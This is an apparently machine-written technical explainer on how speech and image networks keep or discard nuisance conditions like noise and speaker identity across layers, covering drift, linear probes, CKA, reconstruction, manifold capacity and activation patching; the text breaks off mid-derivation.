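# How Neural Networks Separate Nuisance Conditions from Task Content, and What That Predicts Under Distribution Shift

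## Nuisance conditions, task content and distribution shift

Speech recognisers automatically convert recorded speech into text. Suppose a woman says "seven" in a quiet room, on a noisy street and over a telephone line. The three recordings differ a great deal, because traffic covers parts of the word on the street and the telephone line removes the high frequencies. A speech recogniser should write "seven" all three times.

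The traffic and the telephone line are *nuisance conditions*, which are properties of the input that should not change the correct output. The word itself is the *task content*, the part of the input that determines the correct output. Weather is a nuisance condition for a program that finds pedestrians in photographs, and the layout of a question is one for a language model that has to answer it. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as any variable *n* that affects the input *x* but carries no information about the answer *y*. They write this as I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They also prove that for any task with a discrete set of answers there is a nuisance *n* such that x = f(y, n), so the answer and the nuisance together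 determine the input.

Whether a feature of the input is a nuisance or content depends on the task. The speaker's voice is a nuisance in transcription, but it is the content in speaker verification, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (2024) explains that in most applications of verification, the words should affect the result as little as possible. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a speech network called wav2vec2, one tuned for transcription and one tuned to identify speakers. Towards the end of the network, the speaker's identity became harder to recover in the transcription version and easier in the speaker version, where the last few layers held almost nothing else.

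### Layers, representations and the readout

A neural network is a sequence of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and outputs the results as a new list. Training sets the weights. The list that a layer computes for a given input is the *representation* of that input at that layer. Its *depth* is the number of layers between it and the input.

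*Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) describes a speech recogniser built at Microsoft. Its input covers 11 consecutive slices of audio. For each slice, it gives the energy in 29 frequency bands and two measures of how the energy in each band is changing, which makes 29 × 3 × 11 = 957 numbers. The input passes through seven layers of 2,048 numbers each, and a final step turns the seventh layer into probabilities for 1,803 small units of speech sound. A separate procedure then assembles words from these. Telephone-like audio is easy to identify at the input because the seven bands above 4 kHz are zero.

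Yu and colleagues treat such a network as two parts, a stack of layers that transforms the input and a simple classifier that acts on the result. The *encoder* is the part that turns the input into representations, and the *readout* is the later computation that turns a representation into an output. In current recognisers the readout is often a large network itself. Many of the systems compared in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) join an encoder to a decoder that generates the text piece by piece, and in some of them the decoder is a full language model. One can also cut a network at any layer and treat everything after the cut as that layer's readout.

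*Invariance* is the degree to which a representation or an output stays the same when only the nuisance condition changes. Achille and Soatto's strict version requires that the representation *z* carry no information about the nuisance *n*, I(z; n) = 0. Invariance of the output is a much weaker requirement, since a network can output "seven" every time even if its representations differ widely between the room and the street.

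### Measuring errors and noise

The usual score for a recogniser is the *word error rate* (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N words spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If the speaker says "set the alarm for seven" and the recogniser writes "set alarm for eleven", it has dropped one of the five words and replaced another, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/5, or 40%. WER can exceed 100% because added words also count as errors. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports tests in which some recognisers got stuck repeating themselves, and one transcript had a WER above 2,000%. Most benchmarks remove capitals and punctuation before scoring. Scored this way, the best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard averaged a WER of 5.42% on short English recordings in March 2026.

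The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the power of the speech divided by the power of the noise. In decibels, it is ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. At 0 dB the speech and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −2.5 dB the noise has about 1.8 times the power of the speech.

Speech recognisers with similar accuracy on clean audio can differ widely as the SNR falls. De Oliveira and colleagues gave the same recordings to several recognisers and to 20 human listeners, with noise at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. The word accuracy (100% minus the WER) of QuartzNet, a compact network, fell from 94.6% on clean speech to 58.2% in noise. Parakeet, a much larger network that NVIDIA trained on about 120,000 hours of speech, fell from 97.0% to 95.0%, and the human listeners fell from 95.1% to 85.6%. Parakeet is robust to this noise, but its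 word accuracy does not show what happens to the noise inside the network.

### Discarding a condition or keeping it

A network can be robust to a nuisance condition in two ways. It can discard the condition, so that its later representations are the same with or without it. Or it can keep the condition in its representations, where the readout can use or ignore it.

An example representation with two numbers can show the difference. The first number represents content, +1 for "seven" and −1 for "eleven". The second represents noise, 0 in the quiet room and 2 on the street.

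| Recording | Encoder that discards noise | Encoder that keeps noise |
|---|---|---|
| "seven", quiet room | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "seven", street | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| "eleven", quiet room | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| "eleven", street | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

A readout that writes "seven" when the first number is positive and "eleven" when it is negative transcribes all four recordings correctly with either encoder, so nobody could tell from the transcripts which encoder was used.

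Here the readout ignores the noise number, but noise usually changes the content number too. Suppose street noise lowers it by 2, so that "seven" on the street becomes (−1, 2) and "eleven" becomes (−3, 2). A readout that uses only the first number now outputs "eleven" for both. A readout that adds the two numbers gets 1 and −1 and identifies both words correctly. It uses the noise level to correct the shift in the content number, which it could not do if the encoder had discarded the noise level but left the shift in place.

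Real networks sometimes keep a condition in a form that is easy to ignore. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied networks trained on audio alone to predict what sound comes next. They averaged the representations by speaker and by speech sound, and found the directions along which each set of averages varied most. A set of directions that carries one kind of information is a *subspace*, the counterpart of one column of numbers in the toy example. The speaker subspace and the speech-sound subspace were almost at right angles. When Liu and colleagues removed variation along the speaker directions in their largest model, a classifier's error at naming the speaker rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the error at naming the speech sound rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%. A readout for speech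 sounds could therefore ignore the speaker with almost no loss of accuracy. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) suggests that this kind of separation may be a general principle in such models, though that remains a conjecture.

Which way a network goes depends heavily on its training. Achille and Soatto give a theoretical reason to expect some discarding. Call a representation *sufficient* if it retains everything that the input reveals about the answer. For a sufficient representation they prove that

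I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

In words, the information a representation holds about the nuisance is at most the information it holds about the input beyond what the task needs, so removing that surplus also removes the information about the nuisance. They also show that if each layer receives only the previous layer's output, and the last layer is still sufficient for the task, then the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances. It may still be somewhat sensitive to them, and the result needs care in networks with skip connections.

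In practice, much nuisance information survives in trained networks. *Information Dropout* (2016) notes that the top layers of deep networks may still depend on nuisances that are easy to ignore. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares several designs that make predictions through human-named concepts, and only the design with an explicit penalty on surplus information consistently removed nuisances. Some training objectives reward keeping them. A network that must reconstruct its whole input has to encode the traffic noise behind a spoken word as well as the word itself, whereas a network that predicts only the relevant signal does not. *VJEPA* (2026) formally proves this difference.

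### Two kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes every input by a set of attributes. One is the label the model has to predict, and the others are nuisances. For a mammogram, the label might be "cancer" or "benign", and the hospital that took the image would be a nuisance. In this framework, a shift is a change in how often each combination of attributes occurs, while the process that turns attributes into images stays the same.

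In an *unseen condition*, which they call unseen data shift, some value of a nuisance attribute never occurs in training and does occur in use. A model learns to tell circles from squares in red and blue, and then meets green ones. Wiles and colleagues require at least two values in training, because a model that has seen only one colour has had no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant. (A milder version, in which the value is rare in training, they call low-data drift.)

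In a *spurious correlation*, the condition was associated with particular answers in training but no longer is. If nearly all the hearts in the training images are red and nearly all the ellipses are blue, a model can identify the shape from its colour, but this method fails on a blue heart.

Yu and colleagues' telephone experiment provides some of the cleanest evidence on an unseen condition, because the words and speakers stayed fixed. They trained their recogniser on full-bandwidth voice searches and tested it on the same recordings with and without the high frequencies. The WER was 27.5% with them and 53.5% without. When they converted part of the training data to telephone bandwidth, the WER was 28.3% with the high frequencies and 29.3% without. More recent open models still make many errors on call recordings. *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports WERs of about 28% or more in English and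 43% or more in Hindi, and attributes them to training on read, full-bandwidth speech. Those calls differ from the training data in speaking style as well as in channel, so the channel may not be the only cause of the errors.

Either design can fail under a new condition. An encoder that discards noise has learned to cancel the conditions in its training data, but that training doesn't determine how it will handle a telephone line. It might turn "seven" into (−0.3, 0). The readout then outputs "eleven", and the zero in second place doesn't indicate that anything is unusual. An encoder that keeps noise may register the new condition adequately, but its readout can apply a correction that no longer fits. Suppose the telephone line lowers the content number by only 0.5 but scores 3 on the noise scale. "Eleven" becomes (−1.5, 3), the sum is 1.5, and the readout that worked on the street outputs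 "seven". A readout that ignored the noise number would have correctly output "eleven".

Under spurious correlation, a readout can learn to rely on the noise instead of the word. Suppose that in every training recording people say "seven" in the quiet room and "eleven" on the street. If the encoder keeps a number for the noise level, a readout can write "eleven" whenever that number exceeds 1. It will make no mistakes in training, but it will get every "seven" on the street wrong. An encoder that discards noise would prevent this, but it is hard to learn one from these recordings. The noise carries information about the answer there, so it is not a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition, and training for accuracy does not favor removing it. An encoder forced to remove everything that varies with the noise will also remove the word, because the two vary together in the training data.

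Medical speech data seem to contain correlations of this sort. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained classifiers on clinical recordings and gave them only the silent parts. On TORGO, a collection of speakers with and without a disorder of speech muscle control, a classifier using wav2vec2 representations scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. On a collection of people who stutter, a classifier given only silence identified the recording site with a score of 0.89. But on one of the two Parkinson's collections, the same method scored 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and Jouaiti and Ma did not test what happens when the link between room and diagnosis breaks. Still, a classifier that can diagnose people from silence is using something other than their speech. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect,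 after a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reported it earlier for dementia.

A model can also handle distribution shift by keeping the nuisance condition instead of discarding it. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) uses unlabelled data from the new setting to re-estimate how often each answer occurs with each condition. On several image and text datasets, including chest X-rays, this method did better than methods that enforce invariance. It requires training data labelled with the condition.

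The two shifts can also occur together. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 image models and found that combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, with the hardest shift tending to determine how much. They also found that methods that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others, so the two failures may share many remedies even though their causes are distinct in theory.

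Scores on familiar data do little to predict either. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested commercial speech recognisers on recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and Zoom's Scribe both had a word error rate of 0.9% on normal speech. On whispered speech, Gemini's rate was 1.1% and Zoom's was 25.0%. Mansoor and colleagues could not inspect either service's internals, and a speech detector may have removed Zoom's missing words before recognition began.

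Fine-tuning can make a model worse under distribution shift, and a test designed to catch this can miss it. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's Whisper, a general speech recogniser, on 997 hours of Turkish. The fine-tuned model led a public leaderboard on Turkish media speech, with a WER of 9.02% against 11.93% for the best unmodified model. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, its WER was 12.82%, worse than the original model's 11.87%. It also did worse than the original on another team's benchmark of noise and compression, even on clean audio, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gündüz had made an in-house test to catch this kind of damage, but drew it from the same sources as the training data, and it ranked a later fine-tuned version above the unmodified models.

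Researchers can try to predict which failure will occur by measuring the network's internal representations. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the condition from a layer, or they can measure drift, the distance between representations of the same content under two conditions. The toy example suggests that the results will need careful interpretation. If the noise number stays at zero, the encoder may remove noise in general or only the noises tried so far. If it changes, the change may be harmless, helpful or a shortcut, depending on the weight the readout gives the number.

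## How the separation is measured layer by layer

To find where a network discards a nuisance condition, researchers run inputs through the trained network with its weights fixed and store the representation at every layer. They then compute a score for each layer and plot it against depth. Some scores require the same words under two conditions, and others require labelled examples. For the same layer, one score can show a large change under noise while another shows none.

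### Drift between paired inputs

To measure drift, researchers usually make a matched pair by adding noise to a clean recording, which keeps the words, speaker and timing identical. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, did this for eight speech encoders. A speech encoder computes one representation for each short slice of audio, or *frame*, so they averaged over the frames to get a single list of numbers per recording. With h for the clean recording and h′ for the noisy one, they computed the cosine distance

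d(h, h′) = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The dot product h · h′ multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The length ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in h. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

The main alternative is Euclidean distance, ‖h′ − h‖. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, divides it by the length of the original representation and averages over n inputs:

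I = (1/n) Σ ‖h(g·xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)‖ / (‖h(xᵢ)‖ + ε).

Here g is the change applied to the input, such as added noise or rotation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Cosine distance misses changes in vector length. If noise doubles (0.1, 1) to (0.2, 2), the cosine distance is zero, but a readout that outputs "seven" whenever the first number exceeds 0.15 changes its answer. Averaging over frames also loses information because it mixes speech with silence, so a noise in the pause between two words produces drift even though it covers no speech.

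A drift of 0.02 is also hard to interpret without a scale. In Kovalev and Manocha's tests, the last-layer distances of one encoder, wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust, were about a thousand times smaller than those of the other seven. They therefore compared the effect of noise with ordinary variation in speech, using recordings of 24 actors who repeat the same sentences with different emotions. For each encoder and layer, they took the smallest average distance between repeated takes as a lower reference value and the largest average distance between styles of delivery as an upper one. The upper value was 6.5 to 8.2 times the lower. Drift below the lower value is smaller than the change that comes from a speaker repeating the sentence.

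### How a readout responds to drift

Suppose a layer represents "seven" as (0.1, 1), and the readout uses only the first number, outputting "seven" if that number is positive and "eleven" if it is negative. Two noises move the representation as follows.

| Representation under noise | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.2 | "eleven" |
| (0.1, −1) | 1.98 | 2 | "seven" |

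For the first noise, the dot product is −0.01 + 1 = 0.99 and both lengths are √1.01, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.99/1.01, or about 0.02. The cosine distance for the second noise is a hundred times as large, but only the first noise causes an error.

A short derivation explains why. A linear readout computes a score s(h) = w · h + b, where the weights w state how much each number counts and b is a constant. Subtracting the score before the noise from the score after it gives

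s(h′) − s(h) = (w · h′ + b) − (w · h + b) = w · (h′ − h).

In the example, w = (1, 0). The first noise changes the score by (1, 0) · (−0.2, 0) = −0.2, which takes it from 0.1 to −0.1. The second changes it by (1, 0) · (0, −2) = 0. When a readout computes one score per word and picks the highest, the same rule applies to each pair of words, with the difference between their weight vectors in place of w.

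The change in score also equals ‖w‖ ‖h′ − h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the drift. The score can therefore move by at most ‖w‖ times the Euclidean drift, and the angle determines how much of that maximum it moves. If the maximum is smaller than the score's distance from the decision threshold, the output cannot change. If it is larger, the output may or may not change, depending on the angle.

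The same drift can also harm one readout but not another. In the earlier example where street noise shifted the content number, the noise moved "seven" by (−2, 2). This shift lowers the score by 2 when w = (1, 0), but leaves it unchanged when w = (1, 1), the readout that adds the two numbers.

Kovalev and Manocha suggest that this rule may explain cases where drift did not correspond to errors, but they did not measure the angles. The rule is exact only for a linear readout. For a recogniser cut at an early layer, the readout is everything after the cut, which is far from linear. The gradient of the score at h can stand in for w when changes are small, but the approximation may be badly wrong when they are large.

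### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe doesn't need matched pairs. It needs representations from a frozen network and a label for each one, such as "quiet room" or "street". The probe multiplies the representation by a table of weights A, adds constants b and converts the results into probabilities with a standard function called softmax:

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b).

Researchers train A and b on some of the examples and measure accuracy on the rest. If accuracy is well above chance, the layer contains information about the condition that weighted sums can extract. Sevetlidis trained image classifiers only to name the objects in PACS, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in four styles, including photographs and sketches. A linear probe on the layer before the output still identified the style 94.9% of the time.

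A probe can fail even when the layer still contains the information. Suppose a layer represents noise with a single number, which is 0 for quiet recordings and either 2 or −2 for street recordings. No single threshold separates quiet from street, so a linear probe on that number does poorly. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to check whether the number is far from 0.

More powerful probes have the opposite problem, because they can learn the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag, chosen at random from 45, so "ran" might have tag 10 wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random,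 a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and its accuracy on the control task, which measures memorisation, by more than 20 points. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed part-of-speech accuracy.

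The control also changed which layer scored higher, which matters for any plot of probe accuracy against depth. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make each word's identity easier to decode, which would help a probe to memorise.

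A control task for a noise probe might randomly label each speaker "quiet" or "street" and test whether the probe can learn those labels. This would show whether the probe can memorise speakers, but not whether noise is correlated with something else in the recordings. If all the street recordings come from one microphone, a highly selective probe may still be detecting the microphone. Similarly, a probe meant to detect that a language model is being tested may be detecting the format that test questions share.

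### Similarity of whole layers

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) for comparing whole layers. CKA takes two tables, X and Y, with one row for each of the same n inputs and one column for each number in the layer's output. The tables can come from two layers, two networks, or one layer given clean and noisy versions of the inputs. They can have different numbers of columns, so CKA, unlike drift, can compare layers of different sizes.

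The procedure first subtracts each column's average. It then takes the dot product between every pair of inputs within each table, which shows which inputs the layer represents as similar, and measures how well the two patterns of similarity agree. In the linear version, which most researchers use, this reduces to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a table. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by the same number leaves the result unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not make CKA ignore every reversible linear transformation. They prove that an index with that property can't distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many numbers as there are inputs.

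CKA subtracts the average from each set of representations, which removes any shift that applies to all the points together (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026). Noise can easily cause such a shift. In the street example, the clean representations of "seven" and "eleven" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the noisy ones are (−1, 2) and (−3, 2). After subtracting the averages, both pairs become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so CKA is exactly 1. But the noise moved each representation by about 2.8, and a readout that uses only the first number now gets "seven" wrong.

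CKA also gives more weight to directions in which the representations vary more, so a small change in a direction the readout depends on has little effect on the CKA score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which removing the low-variance directions hardly affected CKA, even when it made probes significantly less accurate.

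Davari and colleagues' own experiments show that CKA can fall when nothing important has changed. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and recorded its last layer before the output for 10,000 images. Then they moved all the representations of one class away from the rest, in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly dropped towards 0, although one linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy. They also proved what happens as the distance moved grows without limit. CKA tends to

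[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] × √D,

where ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller of the two groups (moved and unmoved), m is that group's average representation, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the representations and D is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. If only one image in 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 0.0001, so a single outlier can make two nearly identical layers look unrelated.

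Researchers often plot CKA between every pair of layers as a grid. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to make its grid resemble pictures such as a Christmas tree and a goblin while keeping its outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and between 85.3% and 85.7% afterwards. They acknowledge that many applications may never encounter such changes, and recommend using several measures together. *Contravariance Theory* proves that linear CKA can approach zero even for two networks that compute the same function. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests a different similarity measure, based on latent functional maps, and finds that it stayed stable under shifts that preserve the boundaries between classes.

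### Reconstructing the input

One can also try to rebuild the sound from a layer and listen to it. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, trained a separate decoder Dₖ for each layer k of several speech recognisers. The decoder receives the layer's representation hₖ and outputs an estimate of the original audio x, as a chart of energy in 80 frequency bands over time. Training minimises the difference

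L = ‖Dₖ(hₖ) − x‖.

Standard signal processing then turns the chart into sound. The decoder works on one frame at a time because, with access to the whole recording, it could use the surrounding speech to fill in what the layer had lost.

Li and colleagues scored the rebuilt speech with tools made for ordinary audio. They measured how much of the speaker's voice survived with speaker verification systems, reporting the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Guessing gives 50%. One system had an error rate of 3.34% on original recordings and 4.38% on speech rebuilt from the first layer of one recogniser, so rebuilding loses little of the voice when the layer retains it. For noise, they used a standard measure of intelligibility. They also played listeners clips of two different speakers and asked which of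 them had spoken a third clip. On all these measures, the speaker's voice and the noise faded with depth.

Reconstruction does not require a list of conditions, so a listener may notice something that nobody thought to probe for. But the decoder also learns what speech usually sounds like. When the representation does not fully determine the sound, the decoder can lower its error by producing typical speech, which may sound cleaner or less like a particular speaker than the information in the layer justifies. A poor reconstruction may also mean only that the decoder was too weak to extract the information in the layer.

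### Manifold capacity

A probe tests whether one property can be read from a layer, while *manifold capacity* measures how efficiently the layer separates many classes at once. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020) applied this measure to speech recognisers. One network was tested on 50 words, each spoken by 50 people. A layer's 50 representations of one word form a cloud of points, called the word's *manifold*. Differences between speakers spread the cloud out, so a layer that discards those differences should have tighter clouds.

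To measure capacity directly, one labels each whole cloud +1 or −1 at random and checks whether a flat boundary can put all the +1 clouds on one side and all the −1 clouds on the other. Stephenson and colleagues did this for 101 random labellings at a time. With many features a boundary nearly always exists, and with few it almost never does. They searched for the number of features N at which half the labellings were separable, and defined the capacity for P classes as

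α = P / N.

If 50 words need 500 features, the capacity is 0.1 words per feature.

A faster method estimates capacity from the shape of the clouds. It uses the points that determine where the boundary must go. The *manifold radius* R is the average distance of these points from the centre of their cloud, relative to the centre's own length. The *manifold dimension* D is roughly the number of directions in which they spread. For clouds with many dimensions, the capacity is approximately that of a ball with the same radius and dimension:

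1/α ≈ ∫ (R√D − t)² / (R² + 1) φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to R√D,

where φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the radius is zero, each class is a single point and the capacity is 2 classes per feature. With R = 1 and D = 25, it is only about 0.08. Halving the radius raises it to about 0.17, and cutting the dimension to 9 instead raises it to 0.20. A layer can therefore separate words better by making their clouds smaller or by making them flatter.

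The formula assumes that the clouds lie in random positions, but real clouds don't. Stephenson and colleagues removed the directions that the clouds' centres share, and its estimates then closely matched the directly measured capacities. In networks trained to recognise words, capacity for words rose with depth and capacity for speakers fell.

A layer with low speaker capacity can still contain speaker information, and a probe might identify every speaker correctly from it. At a capacity of 0.05, for example, separating 50 speakers would take about 1,000 features, so a layer with 5,000 could still separate them. Capacity also concerns arbitrary groupings of the classes, while the network's readout has to make only particular distinctions.

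### Information present and information used

Drift, probes, CKA, reconstruction and capacity all describe a representation without involving the network's own readout. They can therefore show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sevetlidis gives a short proof that the two can come apart completely. Write a network as an encoder h followed by a readout c, so its output for an input x is c(h(x)). Append any extra information q(x) to the representation, and let the new readout ignore it:

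h*(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c*(u, v) = c(u).

Then c*(h*(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input x, so the outputs and errors are identical on any data, even though the new representation contains whatever was appended.

Sevetlidis checked how much this changes the usual measurements. A network trained to detect smiles in celebrity photographs was 93.0% accurate. Sevetlidis appended labels for 39 other attributes, such as hats and glasses, one at a time. Each time, the linear probe's score for that attribute rose to a perfect 1, an average gain of 0.137 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The smile predictions did not change. Appending random numbers changed the probe scores by less than 0.0001 on average, so the gain came from the information in the labels, not the extra width. On a set of small photographs, appending a code for image changes such as flips and rotations raised a probe's accuracy at identifying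 the change from 59.5% to 79.1%, and also increased Euclidean drift under those changes.

Nobody trains networks by attaching labels that the readout ignores, and Sevetlidis's conclusion holds only if the kind of network under study could include versions with and without such labels. If the readout instead gives a different output for every different representation, then an output that stays the same under noise implies that the representation does too. Recognisers are far from this case, because they reduce thousands of numbers to a few words.

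Sevetlidis also compared ordinarily trained networks on the Waterbirds dataset. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the nuisance is the background, water or land. Most training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a network can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The usual test of this reliance is *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where it is least accurate.

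Sevetlidis trained the same image network, ResNet-18, with several methods, using ten random seeds for each. The methods included ordinary training, a narrow layer that the representation had to pass through, and a variational bottleneck, which penalised information about the input. They also included an augmentation penalty, which discouraged the representation from changing when the image was altered, and contrastive training, which pulled representations of images in the same class together. For each seed, Sevetlidis picked the version of each method closest to the ordinary network in accuracy and loss on validation data, then used a linear probe to predict the background from each representation. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the ten seeds.

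| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 ± 1.4 | 88.7 ± 0.5 | 59.0 ± 11.7 |
| Narrow layer | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 82.1 ± 2.7 | 55.2 ± 8.4 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 ± 1.0 | 85.5 ± 1.2 | 54.5 ± 7.8 |
| Augmentation penalty | 89.0 ± 1.3 | 89.3 ± 0.5 | 63.1 ± 11.9 |
| Contrastive | 88.8 ± 1.8 | 89.3 ± 0.6 | 60.0 ± 7.6 |

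The networks with the lowest probe scores had the worst worst-group accuracy, the opposite of what should happen if readable background information caused the errors. This pattern is uncertain, because worst-group accuracy varied by 8 to 12 points between seeds and most gaps between methods were smaller than that. The probe scores also cover a narrow range, all far above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that making the background somewhat harder to read does not necessarily help, but it provides little evidence about networks that no longer encode the background.

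### Testing use by changing the representation

Researchers have to change the representation and observe the output to learn whether the network uses a property, because a control task tests only the probe.

One way is to remove a direction. If u is a direction of length 1 that carries the property, the edited representation is

h − (h · u)u,

which has a zero along u and is otherwise unchanged. Researchers often find u with a linear probe, remove it, train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. The rest of the network then runs on the edited representation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to study which linguistic properties BERT, a language model from Google, needs to predict words. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task.

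To test whether a network uses nuisance information, researchers need to measure the network's own output. Liu and colleagues removed the speaker directions from their speech models and tested the result with a new classifier for speech sounds. This showed that speaker information and speech-sound information were separable, but a recogniser built on the same representations could still have been using speaker information.

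Removal can mislead by taking out too much. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) removed information from the language model GPT-2 by disabling the attention heads (small components that move information between words) most essential to a linguistic property. It disabled the same number of heads for every property, but warns that those heads may also carry other information, so some of the damage may come from losing that instead. Similarly, if noise and words are correlated in the data, a direction that a probe finds for noise may also carry part of the word. Removing the same number of random directions gives a partial check. Removal can also take out too little, because a second copy of the information may survive in a form that linear probes cannot read.

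If removing the noise level changes a network's answers, then the network uses the noise level, but the test can't show whether it uses it to correct for noise or to guess the word. The readout that adds the content number and the noise number uses the noise number as a correction, and it identifies "seven" on the street, at (−1, 2). Removing the noise number leaves (−1, 0), and the output becomes "eleven". A readout that relied on noise as a shortcut for guessing the word would also change its answers after the removal.

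The other way is to swap activations between paired inputs, which researchers call *activation patching*. One runs the network on the clean and the noisy version of a recording, copies part of one layer's representation from the noisy run into the clean run, and lets the clean run continue. To swap only the direction u, one replaces h with

h + [u · (h′ − h)]u.

By the readout rule, copying the component along u from the noisy run into the clean one changes a linear score by (w · u)[u · (h′ − h)], so it has an effect only if the noise moves the representation along u and the readout has nonzero weight along u. In the example that began at (0.1, 1), replacing the first number with −0.1 flips the output, while replacing the second with −1 doesn't change it. Copying the component from the clean run into the noisy one tests whether restoring it corrects an error.

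The advantage of swapping over removal is that every number it inserts comes from a real input, but it needs well-matched pairs. Adding noise to a recording keeps every frame aligned, whereas recordings of two people saying the same sentence do not line up frame by frame. If later layers receive only the swapped layer's output, swapping all of it reproduces the noisy run, so the test is informative only when one swaps part of it.

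Swapping a part can create combinations that never occur naturally. With the readout that adds its two numbers, "seven" is (1, 0) in the quiet room and (−1, 2) on the street, and the output is correct both times. Copying only the first number from the street run into the quiet run gives (−1, 0), and the output is "eleven". That result alone would suggest that street noise breaks the recogniser, but in real street noise the second number offsets the change in the first.

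## How recognisers discard noise, channel and speaker with depth

By 2013, deep networks had overtaken the older statistical speech recognisers, and Yu and colleagues set out to explain why extra layers helped. On recorded telephone conversations, a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units had a word error rate of 24.2%, while one with seven such layers had a rate of 17.1%. A single-layer network with as many weights as the seven-layer one still had a rate of 22.6%, so most of the gain came from depth rather than size. They proposed that each layer shrinks small changes in its input, so noise that slightly alters the first layer alters the last one even less.

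### How a layer shrinks a small change

The nonlinear function in these networks is the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If v is the layer's input, W its table of weights and a its constants, the output is

v⁺ = σ(Wᵀv + a).

Now suppose that noise changes the input by a small amount δ. The output changes by

δ⁺ = σ(Wᵀ(v + δ) + a) − σ(Wᵀv + a) ≈ D Wᵀδ,

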